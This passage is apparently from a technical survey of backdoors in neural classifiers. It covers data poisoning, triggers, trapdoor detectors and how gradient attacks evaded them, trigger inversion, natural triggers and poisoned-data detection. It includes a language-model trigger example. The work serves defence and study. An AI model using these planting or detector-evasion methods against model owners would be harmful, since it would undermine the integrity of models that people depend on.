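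An earlier paper from the same group, *Progressive Backdoor Erasing via connecting Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks* (Mu, Niu and colleagues, 2022), made a more direct comparison by measuring how far each of the two adversarial examples was from the triggered copy. With a WaNet backdoor, the distance was 15.85 for the backdoored network's example and 48.13 for the clean network's.

Some of this similarity is expected, because nearly all the triggered images and many of the adversarial examples receive the same label, and images with the same label tend to have similar features. In a two-dimensional plot by Niu and colleagues, ordinary images of the target class lie close to both groups. The distances show that the attack moves images towards the target class, but they are weaker evidence that it does so in the same way as the trigger.

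Niu and colleagues speculate that a gradient attack may activate a classifier's "backdoor neurons" without the trigger, because the attack favours the changes that affect the loss most. Poisoned training creates these neurons, which respond to the trigger and strongly raise the target class's score. Gu and colleagues found similar neurons in their traffic-sign network.

### What the theorem guarantees

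They also prove a result for linear classifiers. An attacker adds a fixed pattern P to some training images and labels them as the target class. Let r be the perturbation that an untargeted attack later finds, and r_P the part of it that lies along P. If the perturbation is small enough and the clean images are well separated, then

‖r_P‖ / ‖r‖ ≥ (√2 − 1)a / √( (√2 − 1)²a² + (a + c)² )

where a is the number of poisoned images times the squared length of P. The constant c is √2 K / (e^τ + K), where K is the number of classes and τ is the margin by which the classifier separates the clean images.

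With ten classes and a margin of 5, c is about 0.09. The bound is then 0.21 for a = 0.1 and 0.36 for a = 1, so more poison or a stronger trigger aligns the attack more closely with the trigger. The bound never exceeds 0.38, however large a becomes. This is far above chance, since a random direction in 3,072 dimensions would typically give about 0.02. But it still allows an angle of 67 degrees between the perturbation and the trigger, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the two are "very similar", as Niu and colleagues describe them. The theorem also covers only triggers that add a fixed pattern, which excludes WaNet's warps.

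### A conflicting result

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, ran the same kind of experiment and found no such shift toward the backdoor's target label. They trained CIFAR-10 networks with four types of backdoor and attacked them with an untargeted projected gradient attack. The target label was among the least common wrong labels, and the network with a WaNet backdoor assigned it to only 1.03% of the attacked images.

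Abad and colleagues explain that an untargeted attack crosses the nearest class boundary, and that for most images the backdoor region isn't the nearest. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why Niu and colleagues saw the opposite. The two groups' networks differed considerably. Abad and colleagues started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and reached a clean accuracy of about 79%, compared with about 94% for Niu and colleagues. The WaNet trigger worked only 60% of the time in Abad's networks, compared with 99.5% in Niu's. But a weak backdoor can't be the whole explanation, because Abad's BadNets trigger worked 97% of the time and also produced no shift.

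The size of the perturbation may also matter, because a larger one could reach a region that a smaller one misses. Abad and colleagues used a limit of 8/255 throughout, whereas Mu and colleagues chose different attack settings for each backdoor. The shift therefore seems to depend on how the network was trained and attacked. If the wrong labels concentrate in one class, the network's owner has reason to suspect a backdoor, but an even spread doesn't show that the network is clean.

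### Removing a backdoor with adversarial examples

Niu and colleagues also used their finding to repair backdoored networks. The owner needs a small set of clean, correctly labelled images (for CIFAR-10, they used 2,500, or 5% of the training set). The owner runs an untargeted attack on each image, then trains the network on the resulting adversarial examples with their correct labels. If these examples have the same features as triggered images, the network learns that those features can occur with any class, which breaks their link to the target class. This training lowers clean accuracy, so the owner then trains the network again on the unaltered images.

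The table shows the results on CIFAR-10. In the Input-Aware attack, a second network trained together with the classifier makes a different trigger for each image. The last column gives the results for ordinary fine-tuning, which uses the same clean images but no adversarial examples.

| Backdoor | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Attack success before | Attack success after | Attack success after ordinary fine-tuning |
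|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 94.67% | 94.20% | 100% | 1.09% | 6.53% |
| Blended | 94.63% | 93.98% | 100% | 0.93% | 11.31% |
| SIG | 94.81% | 93.35% | 98.96% | 1.39% | 4.14% |
| Input-Aware | 94.65% | 93.01% | 99.24% | 1.12% | 8.77% |
| WaNet | 94.15% | 94.32% | 99.50% | 0.46% | 12.80% |

Ordinary fine-tuning removes most of the effect on CIFAR-10, but it is much less reliable on other datasets. On photographs from ten ImageNet classes, it left the BadNets trigger with a 95.84% success rate, while adversarial fine-tuning reduced it to 1.69%. Clean accuracy fell from 97.37% to 92.78% in that case, and by 2.4 to 4.8 points on traffic signs, so the repair can reduce accuracy more than the table suggests.

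The difference between the two methods is consistent with the idea of backdoor neurons. Retraining on clean images hardly changes such neurons, as with Hong and colleagues' handcrafted backdoors. Adversarial examples that activate the neurons would let retraining correct them. The repair could also work because training on adversarial examples changes many of the features a network uses.

An owner may have no images known to be clean, so Mu and colleagues began with a random sample of the poisoned training set. They repaired the network with it, kept the training images on which the repaired and original networks agreed most closely, and repeated the process with this cleaner set. On CIFAR-10, this reduced the attack success rate to below 2% for four of the five backdoors, but the rate for BadNets was still 11.30%. A few poisoned images are enough to sustain a BadNets backdoor, and the selection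 failed to remove some of them.

Niu and colleagues later added a separate filter for poisoned images, averaged the weights of successive repaired networks, and trained the network to stop giving the poisoned images the target label. This reduced the BadNets figure to 1.44%. They also report that the repaired networks have 76.13% robust accuracy against ordinary adversarial examples on CIFAR-10. In the same test, standard adversarial training scored 77.49%, which is higher than the best model on RobustBench. The test must therefore have used a weaker attack or smaller perturbations than usual, so the 76.13% is weak evidence of robustness to strong attacks.

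### Trapdoors that catch gradient attacks

A model's owner can also plant a backdoor as bait. Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Gotta Catch ’Em All*, call such a backdoor a trapdoor. They protect a class by training the network to assign to that class any image containing a certain faint pattern. An attacker who wants an image classified that way then searches for a perturbation that lowers the loss for that class. The trapdoor creates a large dip in the loss close to every image, and the search tends to end there.

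The owner trains a trapdoor in the same way as a BadNets backdoor. To protect all the classes, Shan and colleagues gave each one its own pattern of five small squares of random noise, blended into the image at 10% strength. After training, the owner runs many images with the pattern through the network and averages their activations in the layer before the softmax. This average is the trapdoor's signature. When an input arrives, the detector computes the cosine similarity between its activations g and the signature S of the class that the network has assigned:

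similarity = (g · S) / (‖g‖ ‖S‖)

For example, let the signature be (3, 0, 4). An ordinary image with activations (4, 3, 0) has a similarity of 12/25, or 0.48, while an adversarial example with activations (3, 1, 4) has a similarity of 0.98. If the threshold is 0.9, the detector rejects only the adversarial example. The owner sets the threshold by deciding how many clean inputs the detector may wrongly reject.

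Shan and colleagues tried six attack methods on networks for digits, traffic signs, CIFAR-10 images and faces. With trapdoors for every class and a false alarm rate of 5%, the detector caught at least 94% of the adversarial examples in every case. On CIFAR-10, it caught all those made by projected gradient attacks. The face network learned 1,283 trapdoors, one for each person, but its accuracy on clean images fell only from 99.4% to 98.8%. In a traffic-sign network without trapdoors, the detector's comparison didn't separate adversarial examples from clean images, so the planted patterns must have made the separation possible.

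All these attacks targeted a class that had a trapdoor. The results therefore show that a planted backdoor attracts a search for its own target class, but they don't settle whether it also attracts an untargeted search. Niu's and Abad's groups disagree about that.

Shan and colleagues also made adversarial examples on the original network, before adding the trapdoors, and tried them on the trapdoored version. At most 3% produced the intended label, so the trapdoors had changed the network enough that an attacker couldn't avoid them simply by obtaining a clean copy.

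The mathematical argument for trapdoors is more limited than these results. Shan and colleagues prove that the classifier will very probably give the target label to an input whose features are close enough to those of a trapdoored image. They note that this doesn't prove an attacker's search will end at such an input. Other inputs may also cause the error, and the detector has no signature for them.

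In *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, Carlini (2020) used a gradient attack to find images that the network misclassified but whose activations differed from the backdoor's signature, which the defence uses to detect attacks. The detector's AUROC fell to 0.02, far worse than guessing, with perturbations no larger than the defence allowed for. The work took two and a half hours. Carlini also describes a way to attack the detector without knowing the signature.

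Shan and colleagues responded by comparing only a random selection of neurons, which the owner can keep changing, and by planting several trapdoors per class. On handwritten digits, checking a random 5% of the neurons cut the success rate of one of Carlini's attacks from nearly 90% to 40%. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues then broke a CIFAR-10 version with random neuron selection in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent* (2021). Their attacks succeeded more than 99.9% of the time when the detector was set to reject 5% of clean images, and more than 90% of the time when it was set to reject half. Shan and colleagues confirmed that the adversarial examples evaded their detector.

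A planted backdoor gives gradient attacks an easy target but doesn't remove the network's ordinary weaknesses. An attacker who doesn't know about the backdoor will probably find it, while one who does can look for those other weaknesses instead.

### Other triggers for the same backdoor

One can also search a backdoored network for new triggers. Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2021) did this in *Poisoned Classifiers Are Not Only Backdoored, They Are Fundamentally Broken*, using only the network and some test images, without the planted trigger or the training data.

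Sun and colleagues first put a denoiser in front of the backdoored network and averaged its output over noisy copies of the input. Large adversarial perturbations of a classifier smoothed in this way often look meaningful to people, and here they contained conspicuous patches of colour. The team then cut out one of these patches, or made a new patch in the same colours, and pasted it onto other images.

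Sun and colleagues found a patch that worked better than the planted trigger in all six networks for which they report such results, including two backdoored with Turner and colleagues' clean-label attack. In one of the six, a multi-class ImageNet network with a BadNets backdoor, the best new patch worked on 89.20% of the images and the planted trigger on 72.60%. The comparison somewhat favours the new patches, because the best of several is compared with a single planted trigger. Sun and colleagues also tried a black and white trigger meant to make a network classify pandas as aeroplanes. Because pandas share those colours, the smoothed network produced no conspicuous patches of colour, but noisy crops still worked on up to 88.60% of the images, compared with 75.80% for the planted trigger.

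Patches can also fool untampered classifiers on many images, so Sun and colleagues repeated the procedure on clean networks. In their main example, the patches caused errors on only 8.04% and 1.84% of the images. This suggests that the poisoning, not a general weakness of image networks, made the new triggers so effective.

Sun and colleagues conclude that a poisoned classifier has no "secret" backdoor, because anyone with access to the network can find a trigger that works. This is reasonable for the learned triggers they tested, but it doesn't extend to backdoors like Goldwasser and colleagues' signature construction, where making a new trigger would require forging a signature.

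Abad and colleagues attribute the extra triggers to the way a network compresses its input. The networks they studied reduce the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image to 512 features before the final layer, so many different pixel changes can shift the features in the same way as the planted trigger. Similar patterns don't always work, though, since Li and colleagues' small trigger often failed when they moved it slightly.

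To find the relevant shift, Abad and colleagues averaged the features of clean images and of the same images with the trigger. The backdoor direction is

d = (μ_triggered − μ_clean) / ‖μ_triggered − μ_clean‖

where each μ is an average feature vector. As a check, they moved the features of 100 clean images along d without changing the images themselves. At 60% of the distance to the triggered features, the average probability of the target class had risen from 7% to about 90%, and at the full distance it was almost 100%.

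They then changed the pixels of each image with a gradient attack that raised both the probability of the target class and the features' component along d. With a perturbation limit of 32/255, four times the usual limit, the attack succeeded on at least 92% of CIFAR-10 images for each of the four types of backdoor. Abad and colleagues call the resulting perturbations alternative triggers, although each one is made for a single image, unlike the reusable patches of Sun and colleagues.

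### Repairs that remove only the known trigger

Abad and colleagues used their search to test networks that an owner had supposedly repaired. One repair method, BAN, retrains the network while disturbing its neurons in ways meant to expose the backdoor. Another, NAD, retrains it to imitate the internal activations of a clean network. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each repair; chance would give about 10%.

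| Planted backdoor | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| Blended | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Input-Aware | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

An owner who has recovered the exact trigger can stamp it on training images, give them their correct labels and retrain the network. In experiments, this stopped the planted trigger from working, except in the Input-Aware attack, where every image has a different trigger. The alternative triggers often remained highly effective. Retraining on correctly labeled images with the alternative triggers instead didn't help much either. On a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor, they still worked 97.70% of the time afterward.

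Abad and colleagues conclude that these repairs cut the link between one pattern and the target class but leave the backdoor region in place. They recommend that defenders remove the backdoor direction from the feature space. They also see an advantage for detection, since a defender can find the backdoor through some perturbation that activates it, without recovering the original trigger.

The table is weaker evidence for a surviving backdoor than it appears, because ordinary adversarial examples could produce similar numbers. A standard targeted attack, which doesn't use the backdoor direction, reached the target class on 98.18% of images in the unrepaired BadNets network with a limit of only 8/255. Undefended networks without a backdoor are also very vulnerable to gradient attacks. Abad and colleagues showed that the planted triggers don't work on clean networks, but they don't report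 how often the guided search succeeds there. Alignment with d isn't conclusive either, because d points towards the target class and any successful attack on that class may partly follow it.

The patches found by Sun and colleagues are better evidence that a backdoor can respond to triggers nobody planted, because the same procedure largely failed on clean networks. To check a repair, an owner could similarly run one search on both the repaired network and a clean network of the same design. If the repaired network is much easier to push into the old target class, part of the backdoor probably remains. The low success rates that Niu and colleagues report after adversarial fine-tuning are for the planted triggers, so that method still needs this test.

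## Triggers found in classifiers that nobody tampered with

A search aimed directly at a clean network can produce a natural trigger, a pattern that acts like a planted one even though nobody altered the network or its training. Such a search works much better on clean networks than the procedure Sun and colleagues used to recover patches from backdoored networks. Those patches had strong effects on the backdoored networks, but the same procedure mostly failed on clean ones.

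### One change for most images

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single perturbation v that changes the labels of most images. They set two conditions:

‖v‖ ≤ ξ and P( k(x + v) ≠ k(x) ) ≥ 1 − δ

where k(x) is the label that the classifier gives to image x, ξ is the limit on the perturbation size, and δ is the share of images that may keep their label. The search starts with v = 0 and goes through a set of images one by one. If v already changes an image's label, the search moves on. Otherwise, it computes the smallest extra change that would push the image over the class boundary, adds this to v and projects the result back within the limit. It goes through the set again until v works on enough of the images.

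The search used 10,000 ImageNet training images and a limit of 10 brightness levels out of 255, and it produced one perturbation for each of six networks. On 50,000 images not used in the search, the perturbations changed between 77.8% and 93.7% of the labels, depending on the network. The perturbation computed for VGG-19 also changed more than half of the labels in each of the other five networks.

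The search did not aim for a particular wrong label, but the errors still concentrated on a few "dominant" labels. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspect that these labels occupy large regions of image space. So wrong labels can concentrate even without a backdoor, though they did not with the separate perturbations that Niu and colleagues made for each image.

An adversarial patch resembles a planted trigger even more closely, because the attacker also chooses the target class. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be faint and replaced a small part of the image completely. They looked for the patch p that maximises

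E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A rotates or rescales the patch according to t and pastes it onto image x at location l, and ŷ is the target class. E is the average over random images, locations and transformations, so the patch has to work almost anywhere on almost anything.

Brown and colleagues printed a patch for the class "toaster" as a sticker. A standard network classified a photograph of a banana on a table as "banana" with 97% confidence, but as "toaster" with 99% confidence when the sticker was beside the banana. Pasting in a picture of a real toaster worked much less well. Brown and colleagues think the patch exploits the practice of giving a photograph one label even when it shows several objects. They suggest that networks therefore learn to identify the most conspicuous object, and that the patch is more conspicuous to a network than any real object. They did not test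 this explanation separately.

This attack looks the same as the yellow Post-it note on Gu and colleagues' stop sign. But an attacker planting a backdoor can pick almost any pattern, because training fits the weights to it, while here the attacker has to fit the pattern to the existing weights, which requires access to the network or to similar ones. When Brown and colleagues tried their patch on a phone app whose network they had not used to make it, the patch worked only if it filled a large part of the picture.

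### Searching every class for a small trigger

A model's owner can look for a planted trigger with a similar search, called trigger inversion. The best-known method is *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues. They reasoned that a backdoor creates a shortcut to its target class, so changing a few pixels is enough to send any image to that class, while reaching any other class takes a much larger change.

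Neural Cleanse represents a possible trigger as a pattern Δ of colours and a mask m that gives each pixel a number between 0 and 1. As with blended triggers, the altered image is x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ.

For each class t in turn, the method uses gradient descent to find the m and Δ that minimise

L(θ, x′, t) + λ · Σ|m|

over a set of clean images. The first term is small when the network assigns the altered images to class t, and the second is small when the mask covers few pixels. The method adjusts λ during the search so that the trigger works on more than 99% of the images. The result is one pattern per class, and its size is the sum of the mask's values.

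Neural Cleanse then checks whether any pattern is unusually small. It measures how far each pattern's size is from the median size. The median of these distances, multiplied by 1.4826, estimates the standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. Dividing a pattern's distance by this estimate gives its anomaly index. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its pattern is smaller than the median and its index is above 2.

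Here is an example with seven classes. The median size is 58, the median distance is 5, and the estimated standard deviation is 7.4.

| Class | Size of pattern | Distance from median | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 46 | 6.2 |
| B | 50 | 8 | 1.1 |
| C | 54 | 4 | 0.5 |
| D | 58 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 60 | 2 | 0.3 |
| F | 63 | 5 | 0.7 |
| G | 70 | 12 | 1.6 |

The method flags class A, and would still flag it if that pattern had a size of 40, since the index would be 18 / 7.4, or 2.4. The rule detects a class that is unusually easy to reach, which a clean network can also have.

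Wang and colleagues tested a detection method on six backdoored networks for digits, traffic signs and faces. All six had an anomaly index above 3, while the clean versions stayed below 2. The method flagged the correct target class every time, but it also flagged 23 of the 1,282 other classes in one face network and one extra class in another. Wang and colleagues consider these extra flags harmless, because an owner can retrain the network to ignore the extra patterns and lose less than one percentage point of accuracy. Retraining makes the network safer but doesn't show whether the supplier tampered with it.

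The search found patterns smaller than the planted triggers. In one face network, the planted trigger covered 576 pixels, and the search found a pattern of size 171 in the same corner. In another, the planted trigger covered 3,481 pixels, and the search found a pattern of size 311 in a different part of the image. This second pattern still worked, as one would expect if a backdoor responds to triggers nobody planted.

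Neural Cleanse fails if the planted trigger is not small compared with the triggers that would work for the other classes. On traffic-sign images of 32 by 32 pixels, it missed square triggers larger than 14 by 14. It also had trouble when more than eight of the 43 classes had their own planted triggers, because the backdoored classes no longer stood out.

### False alarms

Trigger inversion returns a pattern for every class, whether or not the class has a backdoor. *TABOR* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2019) points out that gradient descent on a neural network always ends at some local optimum, so a detector has to distinguish planted triggers from the other patterns it finds. In the paper's tests, Neural Cleanse reported a backdoor in a clean traffic-sign network. In the original Neural Cleanse experiments, the method had found no backdoor in a clean network trained on the same collection of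 German signs.

Guo and colleagues found that some of the misleading patterns were scattered pixels, some were very large, and others covered the sign itself. They added a penalty for each of these traits to the search and used a more elaborate score to compare the results. Their method correctly reported no backdoor in the clean traffic-sign network and found many planted triggers that Neural Cleanse had missed.

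The penalties depend on assumptions about the attacker. Guo and colleagues considered only simple shapes and symbols near the corners of the image, but an attacker could use other triggers. Some natural triggers are also neither large nor scattered.

### Natural triggers in 56 models

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*, searched 56 downloaded models for natural counterparts to 20 published types of planted backdoor. Forty of the models were image classifiers, 14 processed language, and two analysed program code. The image classifiers came from the official collection of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, and from two popular public repositories, so tampering is unlikely to explain what the search found.

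They define a natural trigger as a fixed transformation that makes a classifier assign most inputs to a target class while people still recognise the original class. The trigger had to be no larger than the planted trigger it was modelled on. The search found 315 natural triggers, at least one in every model. Neural Cleanse found 24 in the same models, and the best existing scanner found 65.

Tao and colleagues compared a natural patch with a planted one on 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photographs. The planted patch changed about 48 by 48 pixels, or 4.6% of the picture. The natural patch, in a standard VGG16 network, changed only about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9%, but it made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to the target class. In a language model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative, adding the word "tomatoes" changed the classification of 90% of the test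 reviews from positive to negative.

How well natural triggers worked depended strongly on their type. The table gives averages over 20 clean CIFAR-10 networks for triggers meant to work on images of every class.

| Type of trigger | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| Half of the image replaced with another picture | 99.95% |
| Faint pattern made for each image | 95.53% |
| Patch | 88.31% |
| Blended pattern | 86.39% |
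| Faint stripes (SIG) | 68.65% |
| Pattern and position chosen for each image (Input-Aware) | 57.73% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 31.50% |

These figures somewhat overstate how well the triggers work, because Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes per network and report the best. Some of the types are also weak examples. If half of a picture shows an aeroplane, classifying it as "aeroplane" is hardly a mistake. A generator that computes a new pattern for every image counts as one fixed transformation under the definition, but it differs little from an ordinary adversarial attack. The patches are the most convincing examples, since each is a single pattern that anybody could paste onto a picture.

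Tao and colleagues used gradient descent to fit each patch to the network, which may explain why their patches worked much better on clean networks than Sun and colleagues' did. A clean network may therefore still have triggers even if a weak search finds none.

### Where natural triggers come from

Tao and colleagues attribute natural triggers mainly to the training data. To test this, they used 100 images to make triggers that worked on three CIFAR-10 networks at once, then tried them on five other networks trained on the same dataset. Most triggers succeeded more than 70% of the time, and the weaker ones worked on about half the images, compared with 10% by chance. The networks had different designs, so the training data are the obvious common factor. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' finding that networks trained on similar data learn the same fragile features. A stricter test would include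 networks trained on different photographs of the same classes.

An association in the data can have the same effect as poisoning. *Training with More Confidence* (Wang, Zhai and colleagues, 2022) explains that a natural trigger can arise when a strong pattern in clean training data goes with one label. Suppose that most training photographs labelled "dog" show a red collar and hardly any others do. The collar then helps to predict the label, and gradient descent strengthens the link as it did for Gu and colleagues' yellow square. Pasting a red collar onto a picture of a cat might then make the classifier label it "dog". Without further assumptions, one can't tell such an accident from an attack by examining the images and labels.

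Most natural triggers are probably harder to recognise than a collar. Tao and colleagues suspect that most exploit low-level features that happen to correlate with a class in one dataset, and they suggest more varied training data as a remedy. Misleading backgrounds, such as those in Hendrycks and colleagues' photographs, are a more visible form of the same problem.

### Training against both kinds of trigger

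Wang, Zhai and colleagues also developed NONE, a training method meant to prevent both planted and natural triggers. It builds on the observation that a trigger that fixes certain pixels moves every image onto a flat surface on which those pixels have the trigger's values. For example, in a three-pixel image, a trigger that sets the third pixel to 1 changes (0.2, 0.7, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.7, 1). If the trigger works on every image, the whole surface must belong to the target class.

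They argue that networks can form such flat regions because many neurons behave almost linearly. A ReLU neuron does this, for example, when its weighted sum is nearly always positive. NONE looks for these neurons during training, discards the images that activate them in unusual ways, resets the neurons and continues training. The geometry describes what a perfect trigger does but doesn't by itself explain why training would create one. The evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

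The NONE defense reduced the average attack success rate across a range of planted backdoors from 93.34% to 1.91%. It was much less effective against natural triggers, whose average success rate in four networks trained on clean data fell from about 71% to 41%. A likely reason is that a planted trigger comes with a distinct group of poisoned images that the method can discard, while the source of a natural trigger may be spread over much of the dataset.

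Another approach is to find triggers during training, add them to images and keep the correct labels. Tao and colleagues tried this on one CIFAR-10 network, using either natural patches or triggers that change an image's overall style.

| Measure | Original network | Trained against patches | Trained against style changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 93.07% | 91.04% | 92.02% |
| Success of patches | 94.99% | 26.93% | 82.12% |
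| Success of photographic filters | 47.56% | 35.93% | 0.00% |
| Success of a "sunrise" style | 89.87% | 73.28% | 35.83% |

Each measurement used new triggers found by searching the retrained network, which is a harder test than reusing the old ones. Each kind of training helped mainly against its own kind of trigger. Universal perturbations were harder to train away. After Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues trained a network for five more rounds on images with such perturbations, a newly computed one still changed 76.2% of the labels, down from 93.7%.

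### What a working trigger proves

An owner who finds a working trigger has found a real weakness, since an attacker could find and use it too, but the trigger doesn't prove that anybody tampered with the network. Every model that Tao and colleagues examined had at least one. A trigger's small size doesn't prove tampering either, since the natural patch in the VGG16 example was smaller than the planted one.

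A trigger is stronger evidence of tampering if clean networks rarely have one like it. Patches with a high success rate are common in clean CIFAR-10 networks, so finding one is weak evidence. A slight warp that works on nearly every image would be more suspicious, since the best natural warps had an average success rate of only 31.50%. The fairest comparison is with clean networks of the same design, trained on the same data and searched equally hard.

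*Gradient Shaping*, by Zhu, Tang and colleagues, reports that inversion methods won nine of 11 rounds of TrojAI, a contest in detecting backdoored models, but also that attackers can plant triggers which inversion misses. A more recent test, in *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* by Yu, Fang and colleagues (2026), is less favourable to inversion. It compared several detectors on 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean networks. The paper's own detector, DFBScanner, checks only the weights of the final layer for a class whose weights differ from the usual pattern, and doesn't search for a trigger.

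| Images | Backdoored and clean networks | Neural Cleanse: caught | Neural Cleanse: false alarms | DFBScanner: caught | DFBScanner: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 20 and 22 | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 180 and 66 | 52.78% | 18.18% | 88.33% | 1.52% |
| Traffic signs | 720 and 78 | 54.16% | 12.82% | 99.03% | 0% |
| TinyImageNet | 280 and 44 | 69.64% | 15.91% | 97.86% | 2.27% |

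The MNIST networks contained only BadNets backdoors, which Neural Cleanse was designed to find. The others also included blended, warped and image-specific triggers. Yu and colleagues had already adjusted Neural Cleanse's threshold for each combination of network and dataset, so a poor threshold doesn't explain the result. FeatureRE, a later method that looks for a trigger in the feature representation instead of the pixels, detected only 26.67% of the backdoored CIFAR-10 networks and wrongly flagged 13.64% of the clean ones.

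These error rates matter most when backdoors are rare. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 models in a public collection have backdoors. At the CIFAR-10 rates, Neural Cleanse would catch about 26 of them and wrongly flag about 173 clean models, so only about one in eight flagged models would have a backdoor.

DFBScanner wrongly flagged two of the 210 clean networks, although many of them probably had natural triggers. Traces that poisoning leaves in the weights may therefore be better evidence of tampering than a working trigger. In a larger test with 382 clean networks, the false-alarm rate rose from 0.95% to 4.19%. The scanner also needs example networks for comparison, and Yu and colleagues trained 160 clean and 864 backdoored ones to set it up. An owner who receives a single model of an unfamiliar design, trained on private data, has no similar networks to compare it with.

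## Finding poisoned examples in a training set

An owner who still has the training data can look for the poisoned examples instead of the trigger, remove them and train a new network. This helps against poisoned data but not against edits to the weights or the architecture. Checking 50,000 images by eye is slow and would miss clean-label poison, so most methods train a network on the suspect data and examine the feature representations it computes.

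### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, take one class at a time. Let hᵢ be the feature representation of image i and μ the average over all images with that label. They subtract μ from every hᵢ and find the direction v, of length 1, along which the centred vectors vary most. Each image then gets the outlier score

τᵢ = ((hᵢ − μ) · v)²

The owner sets an upper limit on the number of poisoned images, removes the top-scoring images from each class, 1.5 times as many as the limit, and trains a network from scratch. With a limit of 500, the owner discards 750 images per class, or 15% of CIFAR-10.

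Here is an example with two features, four clean images and one poisoned image. The average is (1, 0).

| Image | Features | Centred features | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) | 1 |
| Clean | (0, −1) | (−1, −1) | 1 |
| Clean | (1, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Clean | (−1, 0) | (−2, 0) | 4 |
| Poisoned | (5, 0) | (4, 0) | 16 |

The squared centred values add up to 22 for the first feature and 2 for the second, so v is (1, 0) and the poisoned image has by far the highest score. If the first two clean images were instead at (0, 10) and (0, −10), the second feature's total would be 200, v would be (0, 1), and the poisoned image would score 0.

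Tran and colleagues prove that the method works if

‖μ_clean − μ_poisoned‖² ≥ 6σ² / ε

where the two means are those of the clean and poisoned groups, σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction, and ε is the poisoned share of the class. In the table, the squared distance is 25 and the right-hand side is 6 × 0.5 / 0.2 = 15, so the condition holds. In the stretched version, the right-hand side is 1,500. Rarer poison has to lie further away: the means must be 7.7σ apart when 10% of the class is poisoned and 11σ apart when 5% is. Even then, the guarantee is only that some threshold puts less than a share ε of each group on the wrong side. The false alarms could be almost as numerous as the poisoned images.

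The CIFAR-10 experiments went better than this. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images to one class (about 0.5% or 1% of the training set), with a single pixel or a small X or L as the trigger. In each of their eight main experiments with 500 poisoned images, at most seven remained after the removal. With 250, up to 57 remained, but the backdoor in the experiment where 57 remained had been the weakest to begin with. After retraining, the trigger's success rate was at most one percentage point higher than in a network trained on clean data. The same scores didn't find the poison when computed from raw pixels, which Tran and colleagues attribute to training amplifying the trigger's signal.

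A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper in 2018, remained concerned that nobody had tested whether harmless outliers would mislead the algorithm. Tran and colleagues did test the method on a varied class, "pets", made by merging cats and dogs, and it still removed nearly all the poisoned examples.

### Splitting each class in two

The spectral signatures method requires a guess at the amount of poison and removes images even from clean classes. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) added a way to decide whether a class contains poison. Its method reduces the last hidden layer's activations to ten dimensions and uses the standard k-means algorithm to divide each class into two clusters. A stop sign with a sticker and a real speed-limit sign get the same label for different reasons, so they should end up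 in different clusters.

The algorithm always returns two clusters, even for a clean class. Chen and colleagues' most reliable check is to train a new network without one cluster and see how it classifies the images left out. It usually gives clean images the label they already have and poisoned images the label of the class they came from. The owner can then correct the poisoned images' labels instead of discarding the images. Comparing the clusters' sizes takes less computation. Clean classes split no more unevenly than about 70 to 30, so a more uneven split suggests poisoning.

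With 10% of each class of handwritten digits poisoned, the clustering method sorted 99.97% of the images correctly, while clustering the raw pixels sorted only 58.61% correctly. On traffic signs, the method sorted every image correctly with 15% or 33% of the target class poisoned. These are high shares of poison, and later tests with less poison gave much worse results.

### Correcting for the natural spread

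Detection failed in the stretched example above because clean images varied so much in an irrelevant direction. Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021) found in *SPECTRE* that this is common in real networks. They correct for it by whitening, which rescales the features so that clean images vary equally in every direction. In the example, the clean images have a standard deviation of 0.71 along the first feature and 7.07 along the second. Dividing each feature by its standard deviation gives the points in the table again, multiplied by 1.41, and the poisoned image stands out.

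But the owner doesn't know which images are clean. Whitening with the spread of all five images would give both directions a variance of exactly 1 and hide the poison's direction again. Hayase and colleagues therefore use robust estimators, which stay close to the clean mean and covariance even when some of the data are bad. With 4,096 features, these estimators need far more images than a class usually has, so SPECTRE first reduces the features to a smaller number that it chooses automatically. Its outlier score also combines several directions, because an attacker can spread the poison over more than one.

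The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each method removed the examples it flagged as suspicious and Hayase and colleagues retrained the network. In the three-pixel attack, each poisoned training image contains one of three trigger pixels, and the attacker uses all three at test time.

| Trigger and number of poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | Clustering | SPECTRE |
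|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel, 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| One pixel, 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 90.4% | 0.1% |
| One pixel, 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 84.2% | 0.0% |
| Three pixels, 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% |

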